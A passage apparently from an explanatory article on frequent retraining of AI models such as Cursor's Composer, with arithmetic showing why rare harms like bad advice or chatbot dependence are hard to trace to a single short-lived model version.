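| Advice that turns out badly | 30 days | 144 |
| Dependence on a companion chatbot | 6 months | About 880 |

When a chatbot is retrained every five hours, it may be impossible to trace a rare harm to the version that caused it. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would have about 208,000 with each version. If one conversation in 100,000 normally leads to serious harm, each version would have about two such cases. A version that doubled the risk would have about four, which could easily be chance. If that version stayed in use for a month, it would have about 600 cases instead of 300, and a developer who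 was counting them would almost certainly notice.

Cursor can retrain Composer every five hours partly because users usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and people return less often, to judge finished work. Cassano likewise told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was trying to shorten the retraining cycle for now but would eventually have to lengthen it. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot that gives advice about health or money. If its developer waited to learn how the advice turned out, the developer would retrain it every few weeks or months, which is ordinary repeated batch learning.
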